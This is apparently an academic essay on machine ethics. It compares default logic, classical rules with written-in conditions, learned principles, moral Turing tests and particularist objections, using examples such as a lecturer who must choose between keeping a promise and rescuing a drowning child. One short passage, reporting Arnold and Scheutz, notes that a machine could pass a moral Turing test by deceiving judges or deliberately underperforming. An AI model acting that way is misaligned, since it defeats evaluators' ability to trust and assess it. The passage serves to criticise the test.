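Suppose a neighbour asks where your friend is, and nothing bad would come of answering. The program cannot derive that the neighbour is undeserving, so the first line applies and you tell the truth. When the Gestapo ask, the worst consequence of the truth is a murder, so the third line makes them undeserving. This blocks the first line and triggers the second, so you lie. The truth-telling rule is the same in both cases. Constant's principle also requires the rule to include the person you are speaking to, whom the Kantian program leaves out.

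Ganascia points out that this program yields only the lie, though it contains no statement that lying is better than denouncing a friend. But the third line works only if the programmer's values make murder worse than lying. If those values are the ones in the Aristotelian program, murder and lying each count as worse than the other, since neither has been shown to be better. Constant's rule happens to use only the comparison in which murder is worse.

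Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, makes the related complaint that the Aristotelian and Kantian programs' answers merely reflect choices Ganascia made while encoding them. Wright also thinks that Ganascia turns Kant into a consequentialist, because the Kantian program tests whether a society would keep its trust rather than whether a person can coherently will the maxim. Both criticisms seem fair. Ganascia's programs show that a rule can govern ordinary questions and allow an exception for the murderer at the door without anyone rewriting it, but they don't show that any of the three theories is right about the lie.

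### What a Kantian machine would need to know

Thomas Powers considered whether classical logic could capture Kant's test of a maxim, first in *Deontological Machine Ethics* and again in a 2006 paper. Kant's ethics might seem the best case for classical logic because his test looks like a test for contradiction. The machine would suppose that everyone acts on the maxim and forbid the act if a contradiction follows. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warns that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

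*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) represents a maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal. In Kant's example of the false promise, the maxim is to falsely promise to repay a loan, when strapped for cash, in order to get easy money. The universal version, "everyone who is short of money makes false promises to get loans", is consistent on its own. To reach a contradiction, we have to add that lenders who are regularly cheated stop believing promises, and that lenders who don't believe a promise don't lend. Then a false promise cannot get anyone the money, so the maxim defeats its own goal.

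Both additions have exceptions. Some lenders are gullible, and others will lend to a known liar who leaves a gold watch as security. If the machine treats the additions as strict laws, it will find contradictions where there are none, and if it leaves them out, it will find almost none. If they are written as defaults, the machine can infer the contradiction in the ordinary case and withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the borrower has left the watch.

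In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers separates three readings of the categorical imperative: as a bare consistency test, as commonsense practical reasoning, and as a demand for coherence among maxims. The second calls for nonmonotonic logic. As Dyoub and colleagues summarise it, the machine needs common sense to deal with contradictions, and Reiter's default logic is a suitable way to capture the conditions that defeat a maxim. The third resembles belief revision, since the machine would have to adjust its existing maxims whenever it adopted a new one.

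Powers left these as proposals. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) notes that he gave no details of how to formalise or implement them, and calls the problem still open. Singh later implemented a version of the test without Reiter's defaults, using a deontic logic in which obligations depend on circumstances. So a program can run the test itself without default logic. Powers's argument is stronger as a claim about the test's background knowledge, which consists largely of generalisations about what people normally do.

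### Deciding before all the facts are in

A robot that waits until it has excluded every exception will never act. Gryz, a computer scientist, develops this point in *Some Technical Challenges in Designing an Artificial Moral Agent*, whose main example is again a lecturer who passes a drowning child. Gryz lists five problems that the designer of a moral agent must solve and proposes a version of Horty's default logic as the solution to most of them.

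| Challenge | Why it is a problem | What default logic offers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of ethics | Theories may agree on an act but give different reasons for it | Nothing |
| Dilemmas | Standard deontic logic cannot represent conflicting obligations | A separate extension for each side |
| Priorities | Rankings change with context, as when killing is allowed in self-defence | Priorities that are themselves conclusions of defaults |
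| Defeasibility | New facts cancel old obligations | Defaults that exceptions block or stronger defaults defeat |
| "Ought implies can" | Nobody can list everything a rescue requires | A presumption that the act is possible |

Before introducing the logic, Gryz chooses a duty-based ethics, because it seems out of place to talk of a robot's good character and hopeless to rank the benefits of every possible action. Gryz admits that the choice is still somewhat arbitrary.

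The last row is the problem that default logic was built for. AI researchers call it the qualification problem, and their usual example is starting a car. Turning the key works if the battery is charged, there is petrol in the tank, nothing blocks the exhaust pipe, nobody has stolen the engine, and so on. The lecturer's duty to save the child likewise depends on whether she can swim, whether she can reach the water and how fast it is moving. With the default "danger → save", she need not establish any of this first. If she learns that a locked fence surrounds the pond, and her other knowledge implies that she cannot save the child, "save" contradicts what she knows and the default no longer binds. She still needs to know what a locked fence implies, so part of the difficulty is now in her knowledge of the world instead of in the moral rule.

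The answer on priorities is less complete. Gryz describes a self-driving car that must hit either a pedestrian or its own passenger. Both obligations come from a single norm, to save human life, so ranking that norm above others does not help. The car cannot do nothing, and Gryz considers a random choice unacceptable. Gryz concludes that the agent needs a strict ranking of all its obligations. The logic does not supply that ranking, and without it the car has no instruction. Gryz also doubts that a logic can capture which facts are relevant in a given context.

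The need to revise is a weaker argument for default logic over its rivals than it first appears. The table of stored answers described earlier also returns "teach" for the promise alone and "save" once we add the child. The argument does rule out a system that keeps every verdict it has derived, or one that gives no verdict until it knows everything. Gryz concedes that the problem disappears for a machine whose world never changes, though few machines would operate in such a world.

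### What the losing duty leaves behind

The table of answers does worse once the rescue is over or no longer needed. After saving the child, the lecturer ought to apologise to her students and offer them another date. If the child's father pulls him out before she reaches the water, she ought to hurry to the lecture. An entry reading only "save" gives her no basis for either. In Horty's theory the outweighed promise is still a reason, so a program can look it up and act on it.

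The theory also distinguishes duties that are outweighed from duties that never applied. Suppose the students had tricked the lecturer into promising by telling her that the dean had ordered an extra class. A designer could exclude such promises with a further default, as in the lifeguard case. If the lecturer has a good enough reason to stay at home, she does so whether or not she was tricked, but she owes an apology only when the promise was outweighed. A list of exceptions attached to the promise rule would treat the two cases alike, unless the designer also recorded which exceptions leave something owed.

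Horty's definitions don't produce the apology by themselves. The language described above has no sentence for "this default was defeated", so the designer would have to add one or write a separate program that inspects the winning scenario.

Wright's work on law gives a more concrete example of such a record. In one program, a shooting meets the legal definitions of both murder and self-defence. One rule forbids murder and another permits killing in self-defence, and each holds unless something qualifies it. When Wright requires the program to reach a ruling, it returns two answer sets. In one, the murder rule gives way and the shooting is permitted, and in the other the self-defence rule gives way and it is forbidden. Wright wants a court or legislature to choose between them. The designer then writes the choice into the murder rule as a named exception for self-defence. The program now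 permits the shooting, but its output still lists the act as a murder in the program's legal terms, along with the exception that excused it.

Wright argues in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that a logic for law should expose conflicts like this one so that someone can resolve them explicitly. Wright's reason is Kantian and specific to enforceable law, which has to be consistent. It does not apply directly to private morality, where no court has the authority to settle whether a promise outweighs a favour.

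### Reasons for the people affected

The students may also want to know why there was no lecture. Dyoub and colleagues argue that verified good behaviour is not enough to justify trust in an autonomous system, and that the system should also be able to explain to an ordinary user what led it to a decision. They favour logic programs because people can read the rules, and because a rule's conditions give the grounds for its conclusion. In their view, statistical learning finds correlations without explaining why they should hold.

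Different reasons can also support the same correct verdict. As Gryz notes, a consequentialist might defend keeping a promise on the grounds that it builds trust, someone who believes in duties might cite the duty itself, and a virtue ethicist might cite what a good person would do. People may accept one of these explanations and resent another, so a designer who stores only the verdict leaves out something people care about.

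This argument favours explicit rules in general, since a classical rule with its exceptions written in is as readable as a default, at least while the list of exceptions is short. The advantage of defaults is that they provide a fuller explanation. "A child was in danger" explains the rescue, but the students are owed something closer to "I had promised you, a child was in danger, I could not do both, and the child mattered more", and a default theory contains each of those parts.

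Modelling moral reasoning does not require the machine to deliberate as a person does. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), the reprint of Powers's paper, opens by asking only whether a machine could exhibit a simulacrum of ethical deliberation, and adds that a great many humans may do no better.

### Considerations that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, has an argument that threatens the whole project. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can count in favour of something in one case and count against it, or not count at all, in another. In one of his examples, if an object looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the object is blue. Dancy holds that moral reasons work the same way, and concludes that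 there are no true moral principles, because a principle would have to give a consideration the same force in every case.

Horty replied in a 2007 paper that shares its title with his later book. He accepts holism and denies that the conclusion follows. The drug case needs three defaults:

- δ₁: looks red → red
- δ₂: looks red ∧ drug → blue
- δ₃: drug → Out(d₁)

If you know only how the object looks, δ₁ is triggered, and its premise is a reason to believe that the object is red. When you learn about the drug, δ₃ takes δ₁ out of consideration, so the look is no longer a reason for that belief, and δ₂ supports the belief that the object is blue. The three rules stay the same, but whether the look counts as a reason depends on which of them apply. The tricked promise works the same way, since the default about promises remains in the theory although that promise gives no reason to act. Holism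 is therefore compatible with general rules, as long as the rules are defaults.

Dancy could object that the second rule makes the look and the drug together the reason for "blue". He distinguishes a reason from the background conditions that enable it to be one, so on his view the look alone is the reason, and the drug only changes what the look favours. This objection concerns what reasons are, but it does not affect which conclusions the rules support.

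The particularist's more damaging reply would be that the problem recurs in Horty's defaults, which are fixed before the case arises, including the ones that specify when others drop out. On this view, new situations can always switch a reason off in ways that no existing default covers, so no finite set of defaults captures what a competent person knows.

If, as particularists hold, any consideration could be a reason in a suitable context, then pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces seem to have the same moral standing. To avoid this, some particularists distinguish default reasons, which count unless something switches them off, from reasons that count only in special circumstances. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing the distinction are either implausible or too weak to help. A particularist who draws it accepts that some considerations count as reasons unless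 an exception applies, which is close to what Horty's rules express. Dancy can accept this and still deny that anyone could write down all the rules.

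## The case for encoding only the conclusions

Horty uses three defaults for the drug that swaps red and blue, but once you know whether you have taken it, two strict rules give the same answers. When an object looks red, the rules are to believe that it is red if you have not taken the drug and that it is blue if you have. Neither rule has exceptions, so neither ever has to be excluded from consideration. Researchers who would encode only the conclusions think designers can treat moral principles the same way.

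Part of their case is moral. The drowning child has a claim to be rescued, but not to have the rescuer first consider a promise and then set it aside. Nobody would think a lecturer treated the child worse by jumping in without a thought for her students. We can judge a machine by the same standard. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a paper on how to check ethical reasoning systems, takes the primary goal to be that the system always chooses the most ethically correct action.

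A designer can also list the actions that defenders of default logic say an outweighed promise still calls for, such as apologising and offering another date. The entry for a binding promise and a drowning child could read "save the child, then apologise and offer another date", while the entry for a promise obtained by a trick could leave out the apology. The designer could also store an explanation for the students. The entries grow longer, and someone has to foresee each of these cases, but the machine still doesn't need a model of how the promise was defeated.

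### Reasons stated in full

The other part of the case is that a properly stated principle already contains its conditions. Hooker and Kim develop this argument furthest. They describe an action as an "action plan", written C ⇒ A, meaning that the agent takes the conditions C to be sufficient reason for the act A. The conditions must be jointly sufficient, so that the agent has decided to act whenever they all hold. If she hasn't, her list of reasons is incomplete.

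Suppose the lecturer says she will teach because she promised to, but she would not teach if a child were drowning. On this account, the promise was never her whole reason. Her plan had a further condition, which she left out because it did not matter on an ordinary morning. The apparent exception is a part of her principle that she failed to state.

An agent could make any plan look acceptable by adding enough conditions, as with the ambulance's separate instructions for each route and time of day. Hooker and Kim therefore require the conditions to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren to reach an appointment with his boss. If he would also use it when late to collect his children, the conditions in his plan should include neither the boss nor the appointment.

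Hooker and Kim derive their ethical rules from a premise they call the universality of reason: whether a reason is valid does not depend on who has it. If I take C to justify A for me, I must take it to justify A for anyone to whom C applies. I must therefore be able to believe, without irrationality, that everyone with my reasons could act as I do while my reasons still hold. In the notation of quantified modal logic, which adds operators for possibility to a logic with "all" and "some", agent a's plan passes only if

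◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ∀x means "for every agent x", P(S) means that S is physically possible, and ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S. Hooker and Kim apply the test to someone who steals a watch from an open display:

1. His reasons C are that he would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one. The act A is the theft.
2. Suppose that everyone with these reasons steals.
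3. Shops would respond by locking up their watches and installing security systems.
4. He could then no longer get away with it, so C(a) would be false.
5. He cannot rationally believe that all the parts of the formula could be true together, so the theft is unethical.

Kim and colleagues call the formula with its blanks filled in a "test proposition", whose truth is to be checked by observation. In the watch example, researchers could ask shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread.

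The test can allow acts that a short rule would forbid. Hooker and Kim consider the employees in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. The employees lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with that reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers but would still learn nothing from them, so the lie passes. Ganascia's Kantian program forbade a similar lie because it tested lying in general. Hooker and Kim test only lying done for this particular reason, so they need no exception to a rule against lying.

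A second principle requires agents to respect one another's autonomy, which Hooker and Kim define in terms of action plans. A pedestrian plans to cross the road to catch a bus if no cars are coming. She steps out without noticing a car, and a companion pulls her back. Although he uses force, he does not interfere with her plan, because her plan requires that no car is coming and his requires that one is, so the two can never apply together. Again, the apparent exception (respect people's autonomy, except to save their lives) follows from conditions already in the plans.

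The third principle is to choose, among the plans that pass the other two tests, one that the agent can rationally believe will produce at least as much expected utility as any other. At the pond, the three principles favour the rescue. If everyone broke a promise when a child's life depended on it, people would still make promises and rely on them, because such emergencies are rare, but they would not if everyone broke promises for convenience. A plan to teach no matter what happens might pass the first two tests, but it produces far less good than the rescue. The lecturer does not have to rank the duty to keep promises against the duty to save lives, although comparing utilities partly replaces the ranking in Horty's theory.

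### What Hooker says about nonmonotonic logic

Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2021 one mentions default or nonmonotonic logic. Hooker discusses it in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a short position paper in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu (2024). He notes that people often ask how formulas like his can deal with exceptions, which may seem to require nonmonotonic logic. He replies that his principles apply to an act together with its rationale, which can be as specific to the context as necessary. He adds that nonmonotonic logic is unnecessary because it accounts for a reasoning process, while a test proposition need only state the outcome of one.

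These claims are separate, and the second is weaker. *Two Modes of Nonmonotonic Consequence* (2022) maintains that a standard for what counts as logical in nonmonotonic reasoning answers a "what" question, not a "how" question. Horty's definitions likewise specify which sets of defaults are acceptable but not how to find them. A default theory therefore specifies an outcome as much as a test proposition does. Hooker's first claim does not depend on this, since a designer could accept that default logic specifies outcomes and still prefer to write the conditions into the rules.

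Hooker and his co-authors evaluate a plan together with its reasons, so a machine could do the right thing every time and still have a rule that fails their test. They have described their aim in different ways. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, set out to "simulate genuine human ethical reasoning" and criticised other designs for failing to do so. They dropped that phrase in the 2021 version, though they still hoped for machines with a moral sensitivity that mimics the human conscience.

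The proposal makes limited use of the logic. Kim and colleagues say they borrow only its notation and do not define a deductive system, though *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald 2022) describes the proposal as a version of Kantian ethics cast in deontic modal logic. In Hooker's position paper, the machine runs on ordinary if-then rules, and a separate system decides offline which rules are ethical by evaluating the test propositions.

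The moral principles stay fixed, but new evidence can still force someone to withdraw or revise the conclusions that depend on them. Hooker reads ◇S as "it is rational to believe S, given available evidence", and a rational belief can become irrational when the evidence changes. A designer might approve a rule for a delivery robot and then learn that pedestrians would react badly if every robot followed it. Powers wanted to use default logic for this kind of background knowledge, whereas Hooker assigns it to machine learning.

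### Strict rules with unstated assumptions

Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine philosopher of law, proposed a way to keep classical logic without requiring anyone to write out all of a rule's conditions. He had worked with Gärdenfors and Makinson on the theory of how beliefs change, and in papers from the 1990s he applied related ideas to defeasible rules. On his analysis, someone who says "if you promise, you ought to keep your promise" is asserting a strict conditional whose antecedent is only partly spoken. Writing A > B for the defeasible conditional, he defines it as

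□(fA → B)

The box means "necessarily", the arrow is the ordinary "if... then", and fA stands for A together with the assumptions that normally go with it. For the lecturer, f(promise) might be "she has promised to teach, nobody is in danger, and she did not promise under duress". Whenever all of that is true, she ought to teach.

Alchourrón requires the expanded statement fA to entail A, and to be possible whenever A is possible. The second condition explains why the rule fails at the pond. The expansion of "she has promised and a child is in danger" cannot include the assumption that nobody is in danger, because that would be a contradiction. So "promise > ought to teach" does not entail "promise and danger > ought to teach". A more specific antecedent can bring different assumptions, even though in this logic adding premises never removes a conclusion.

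When a classical rule has its exceptions written in, the lecturer can no longer conclude from her promise alone that she ought to teach. On an ordinary morning she might add the premise "nothing unusual is going on" and reason classically. When she sees the child, she gives up that premise and the conclusion that depended on it. She has changed a belief, but her original inference is still valid.

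A similar defence appears in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015), which has a chapter on formalising defeasible reasoning in classical logic. It argues that classical logic is useful even when we know little for certain, because we can use it to reason about probabilities. "The hall is probably open, given that it is Monday" and "the hall is probably closed, given that it is Monday and there is a notice on the door" can both be true, so learning about the notice doesn't contradict either statement.

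Someone who prefers default logic can fairly ask when the lecturer may add the premise that nothing unusual is happening. In Reiter's logic, the default's justification determines this. Alchourrón's f stands for the assumptions but does not specify when she may rely on them, so a machine built on his analysis needs a separate policy for making and dropping assumptions. His analysis does show that the existence of defeasible rules does not by itself refute classical logic. The remaining disagreement is about where a designer should put the presumption of normality.

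### Principles learned from agreed answers

The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, describes a four-step method that begins with verdicts: find cases on which people generally agree, identify the features and duties that matter in them, form a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build that principle into a system. Their MedEthEx program advises on medical dilemmas, EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication, and GenEth extracts principles for several other domains.

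Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) explain in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* that the first two programs give each duty a weight and favour the action with the largest weighted sum. All three programs learn when one action "supersedes" another through inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces readable rules.

The case of the patient who refuses a medicine shows what the learning has to do. The scores are again for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The first row below is the original case, and the second is an invented variant in which the patient will suffer some harm without the medicine.

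| Case | Notify | Don't notify | Agreed answer | Sums with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit, no harm | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) | Don't notify | −1 and 1 |
| Some harm without the medicine | (1, 1, −2) | (−1, −1, 2) | Notify | 0 and 0 |

Equal weights reproduce the first answer but give a tie in the second case. If the system doubles the weight on harm, notifying scores 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 in the second case and not notifying scores −2 − 1 + 2 = −1. The first case involves no harm, so its sums stay the same, and the system now returns both agreed answers.

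A simpler principle, "notify only if the patient would otherwise come to harm", also fits both rows. Suppose the medicine would do a lot of good and the patient is only mildly reluctant, so that notifying scores (0, 2, −1) and not notifying scores (0, −2, 1). With harm counted twice, the sums are 1 and −1, which favours notifying, but under the simpler principle the system should not notify. The first two cases don't show which principle is right, so the designers have to ask the ethicists about the third. According to Hooker and Kim, the principle that the Andersons' system learned covers this kind of case. Under that principle, a health care worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if the decision causes any harm or involves a severe failure to do good.

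Dyoub and colleagues use a similar technique to teach a customer service chatbot which answers are unethical. The trainer starts with an answer that claims, without good evidence, that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and labels it unethical. The program infers from this one example that every answer is unethical. The trainer then labels a well-supported answer acceptable, and the program narrows its rule to answers without supporting evidence. Although Dyoub and colleagues regard ethical rules as defaults, their program handles this counterexample as Hooker would, by adding a condition to the rule.

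Hooker and Kim object to the Andersons' reliance on ethicists' intuitions, citing evidence that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions and that professional ethicists' intuitions are not much better than other people's. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine decide, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice. They also doubt that a score can represent autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule out the testimony, but with only one shareholder, −2 is enough. It is hard to see why the wrong done to her should depend on the number of shareholders.

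Kim and colleagues add that nobody can check whether experts tend to have correct intuitions without first knowing which principles are correct, and that anyone who knew this could use the principles directly. But Hooker and Kim also rely on agreed verdicts to some extent, if only to decide whether they have formulated a principle correctly. They present it as a merit of their own principle that it permits lying to the Gestapo to protect a friend. Ganascia's Kantian program requires betraying the friend, and most people would reject it for that reason.

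### The moral Turing test

If only a machine's verdicts matter, a natural way to test it is to compare them with ours. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a "moral Turing test" in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version limits the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than chance. The test is appealing partly because people who disagree about ethical theory could still agree on the result.

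Allen and his co-authors pointed out that this test rewards skill in talking about morality, so they considered a version in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did. But a machine might fail that version because it behaved noticeably better than the person. They therefore described a comparative test, in which judges say which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it significantly more often than the person.

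*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the Andersons' variant, an "ethical Turing test" that compares the action a machine selects in a dilemma with an ethicist's choice. The machine passes if enough of its answers match. This is a higher standard than resemblance to an ordinary person, but it is subject to disagreements among ethicists.

In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published the results of a modified moral Turing test of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 adults in the United States rated moral evaluations written by people and by the model, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness, which amounts to passing the comparative test. When asked to identify the source of the evaluations, however, they did significantly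 better than chance, so the model failed the original test. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognised the model's evaluations because they seemed better than the human ones, as Allen and his co-authors had anticipated.

Danica Dillion and colleagues followed this in 2025 by comparing a later model, GPT-4o, with *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's. Both experiments measured how readers judged written answers. They support the claim that a machine can produce moral opinions that people find at least as good as a human's, but they don't show that the machine would act on those opinions, and readers may have preferred its answers partly because the prose was fluent.

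Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in *Against the moral Turing test* (2016) that imitation is the wrong basis for evaluation. A machine could pass a moral Turing test by deceiving the judges or by reaching good answers through poor reasoning. It could also pass while performing below its ability, because the test only requires it to match humans. If the machine later did something terrible, its pass would not help anyone find out why or who was responsible. Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification, which requires designers to build transparent, accountable reasoning processes that reliably predict how the system will perform.

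Those who care about verdicts can stop requiring a system to imitate humans and still keep much of their position. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes two kinds of property that designers can try to prove about an ethical system. One is that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, for instance by always choosing the least unethical action. The other is that the rules give the right answer in specified scenarios. For example, the researchers tried to verify that a smart home system would always choose to evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day and whatever else was going on. Such a proof covers every situation the model can represent, including ones no judge would have thought to ask about, and it doesn't depend on whether the system sounds human.

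Verification requires a design that people can inspect. Kim and colleagues accept this, and largely agree with an earlier call by Arnold, Scheutz and Daniel Kasenberg for systems that represent their moral principles explicitly. But strict rules with their conditions written in are also explicit, so the demand for accountability counts against an opaque system trained only on verdicts, not against Hooker's proposal. Meeting that demand does not supply the verdicts, though. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* concedes that "the most ethically correct action" may be impossible to formalise, and that a system may misrepresent the values of the people it affects even after they have approved its rules.

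## The case that exceptions are not a matter for logic

Horty handles exceptions to a moral principle by adding further defaults, and Hooker handles them by adding conditions to the rule. Both assume that a principle and the facts together can support a verdict on a case, and that a designer can write down what the exceptions depend on. Critics reject one or the other assumption, for largely unrelated reasons. One objection concerns the meaning of sentences like "lying is wrong", another the nature of moral skill, and another the difficulty of getting a machine to attend to the relevant facts.

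### "Lying is wrong" and "ducks lay eggs"

Linguists call sentences such as "tigers are striped" generics. They generalise without a word like "all" or "most" and remain true despite exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only females of reproductive age do. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true, although only about 1 per cent do. We don't accept "books are paperbacks", even though most books are. Thakral (2023) argues in *Moral Principles as Generics* that ordinary moral principles are generics too.

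The argument relies on two features of generics that Thakral calls Resistance and Non-Numerity. Resistance means that counterinstances need not make a generic false. Stealing would still be wrong even if most actual thefts were excusable. Non-Numerity means that a generic carries no information about how many instances fit it. If someone asks how many thefts are wrong, "stealing is wrong" is not an answer. Generics also vary in strength, as moral principles do. Lying to save a life may be right, but it is hard to find a realistic exception to the principle against torturing babies. Similarly, "bishops move diagonally" seems to have no exceptions.

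This affects what we can infer from a principle. Consider the following inference:

1. Frogs jump.
2. Kermit is a frog.
3. So Kermit jumps.

Several theorists treat "frogs jump, Kermit is a frog, so Kermit jumps" as a good defeasible inference, which we would withdraw if we learned that Kermit has a genetic defect. But "ducks lay eggs, Beaky is a duck, so Beaky lays eggs" has the same form, and we shouldn't accept it. Thakral argues that the generic premise does not support the conclusion in either case. If the conclusion about Kermit seems reasonable, that is because we also believe that most frogs jump, and that belief supports it.

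The argument implies that the lecturer's principle about promises and the fact that she made one do not by themselves support the conclusion that she ought to teach. Any support has to come from something else, such as what she knows about how often promises like hers are binding. Thakral concludes that moral reasoning is neither deductive nor defeasible, and that we should be cautious about drawing verdicts from principles. Principles can still explain why a particular theft is wrong, and they may be essential to moral education, since children master generics before they use words like "all" and "most".

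Thakral directs this argument at Horty and the philosopher Alan Thomas, who independently defended a nonmonotonic account of moral reasoning. Thakral concentrates on Horty, because Thomas takes nonmonotonic reasoning to lead to particularism, which fits the generic view well. A default about theft, like the generic, contains no information about frequency, so Horty needs to explain why anyone may presume that a particular theft is an ordinary one. He could reply that normal cases greatly outnumber abnormal ones. Dancy objected that moral thought can't depend on such a fact about the world, and Thakral adds that even if it were true, the principle alone would not justify a belief about a particular case.

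Thakral also suggests why the presumption feels natural. Psychologists have found that people who accept a generic tend to accept the corresponding universal statement too. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that the same happens in morality, where people are drawn to "all lying is wrong" because they mistake it for "lying is wrong". Thakral suggests that the tendency to reason by default could be a similar overgeneralisation.

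A defender of defaults can answer that a default is a policy for drawing conclusions, not the meaning of an English sentence, so we can adopt one for frogs without adopting one for ducks. Beaky's case shows that we can't turn every true generic into a default, but not that every default is unjustified. Defaults can also be justified by something other than frequency. The presumption of innocence is justified by the harm a wrongful conviction does, and a presumption in favour of keeping promises might have a similar basis, since students can't plan around a lecturer who treats her promise as binding only after checking for exceptions.

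Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that the normality behind default reasons does not depend on how many cases are normal. A promise might normally give a reason because of what promises are for, however many actual promises are extorted. This explains how a default can be sound without any claim about frequency, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the lecturer would still need some reason to treat her promise as normal if most of the promises around her were extorted.

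The argument from overgeneralisation seems weaker. Someone who reasons by default from "lying is wrong" withdraws the conclusion when the Gestapo knock at the door, so she has not confused the principle with "all lying is wrong". The designer still has to justify each default separately, because the truth of the corresponding moral principle is not enough.

### Seeing what a situation requires

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, raises a different doubt, about whether anyone could write the principles down. He argues that a kind person reliably sees when a situation calls for kindness, and that this takes more than a tendency to spare people's feelings. Sometimes a plan will upset one person, but what matters is that someone else has a right to have it carried out. To be kind without acting wrongly, she has to recognise when fairness comes first, and the same goes for every other virtue.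 McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity to what situations require.

His case that no set of rules captures this sensitivity runs roughly as follows.

1. As Aristotle held, the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to the person who wrote it, even though she has not changed her mind.
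2. People resist this because they assume that acting consistently means following a rule that someone could state. Wittgenstein undermined the assumption with a pupil who learns to add 2, gets everything right up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on as before. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out.
3. What keeps the rest of us together, even in arithmetic, is a shared sense of what is similar to what, which belongs to what Wittgenstein called a "form of life".
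4. Moral judgement rests on the same kind of background. It can therefore be consistent and correct without a formula, and pupils can learn it from a few examples and some discussion, because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers.

The conclusion depends mostly on the first step, and McDowell offers little argument for that step beyond saying that a complete code should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". The other steps mainly remove a reason for rejecting it.

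McDowell then applies the idea to conflicts between concerns. On an account he takes from David Wiggins, practical reasoning has one premise about something worth wanting and another about what can be done about it in the situation at hand. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend acts on a concern for her friends and on the fact that this one is in trouble. Other concerns could have moved her, so we need to explain why this one did. A single ranking of concerns would explain it, as would separate rankings for different types of situation. McDowell rejects both explanations because nobody can set such rankings in advance for every predicament. On his view, she acts on this concern because she sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact. If he is right, the problem also affects Horty's theory, where priorities are rankings and the defaults that establish them are rankings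 for types of situation.

McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. For someone with real courage, the danger is "silenced" rather than outweighed, which means that in that situation it is no reason at all to run away. Horty can represent silencing as exclusion, although McDowell would deny that anyone could list every case in which it happens. Silencing seems the wrong description of the pond case, however. If the child's danger left the promise with no force, it would be hard to explain why the lecturer owes her students an apology.

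The case that exceptions are not a matter for logic does not require particularism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines as the denial that morality is best understood in terms of principles. Someone could reject Dancy's holism, holding that a promise always gives some reason to keep it, and still agree with McDowell that no formula determines what to do when promises conflict with other concerns.

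### From moral sensitivity to machines

In 2024 the philosopher Joris Graff used this tradition to question whether machines could be morally competent, drawing on McDowell, Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum. *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, argues that current AI systems, and any we can foresee, do not have moral reasons because they do not share our form of life. A system is "functionally moral" if it responds to the morally salient features of a situation, whether or not it has reasons of its own. Graff argues that we can't trust AI systems to do this across a wide range of situations either, because they lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features matter.

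The thesis allows that functionally moral systems may be feasible in limited domains, and it develops a numeric version of Horty's logic that could contribute to them. The Andersons' program for patients who refuse their medicine shows why limiting the domain might help. The program deals with a few kinds of consideration, so its designers can test its answers on a large share of the cases it will handle.

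The argument is vulnerable where it infers that because nobody can state something, no machine can do it. McDowell denies that any formula could serve as a premise about how to live. A trained neural network contains no such premise. It does arithmetic on numerical weights, and nobody can read moral principles off them. Uncodifiability therefore counts against the written rules of Horty and Hooker more than against a system that learns from examples.

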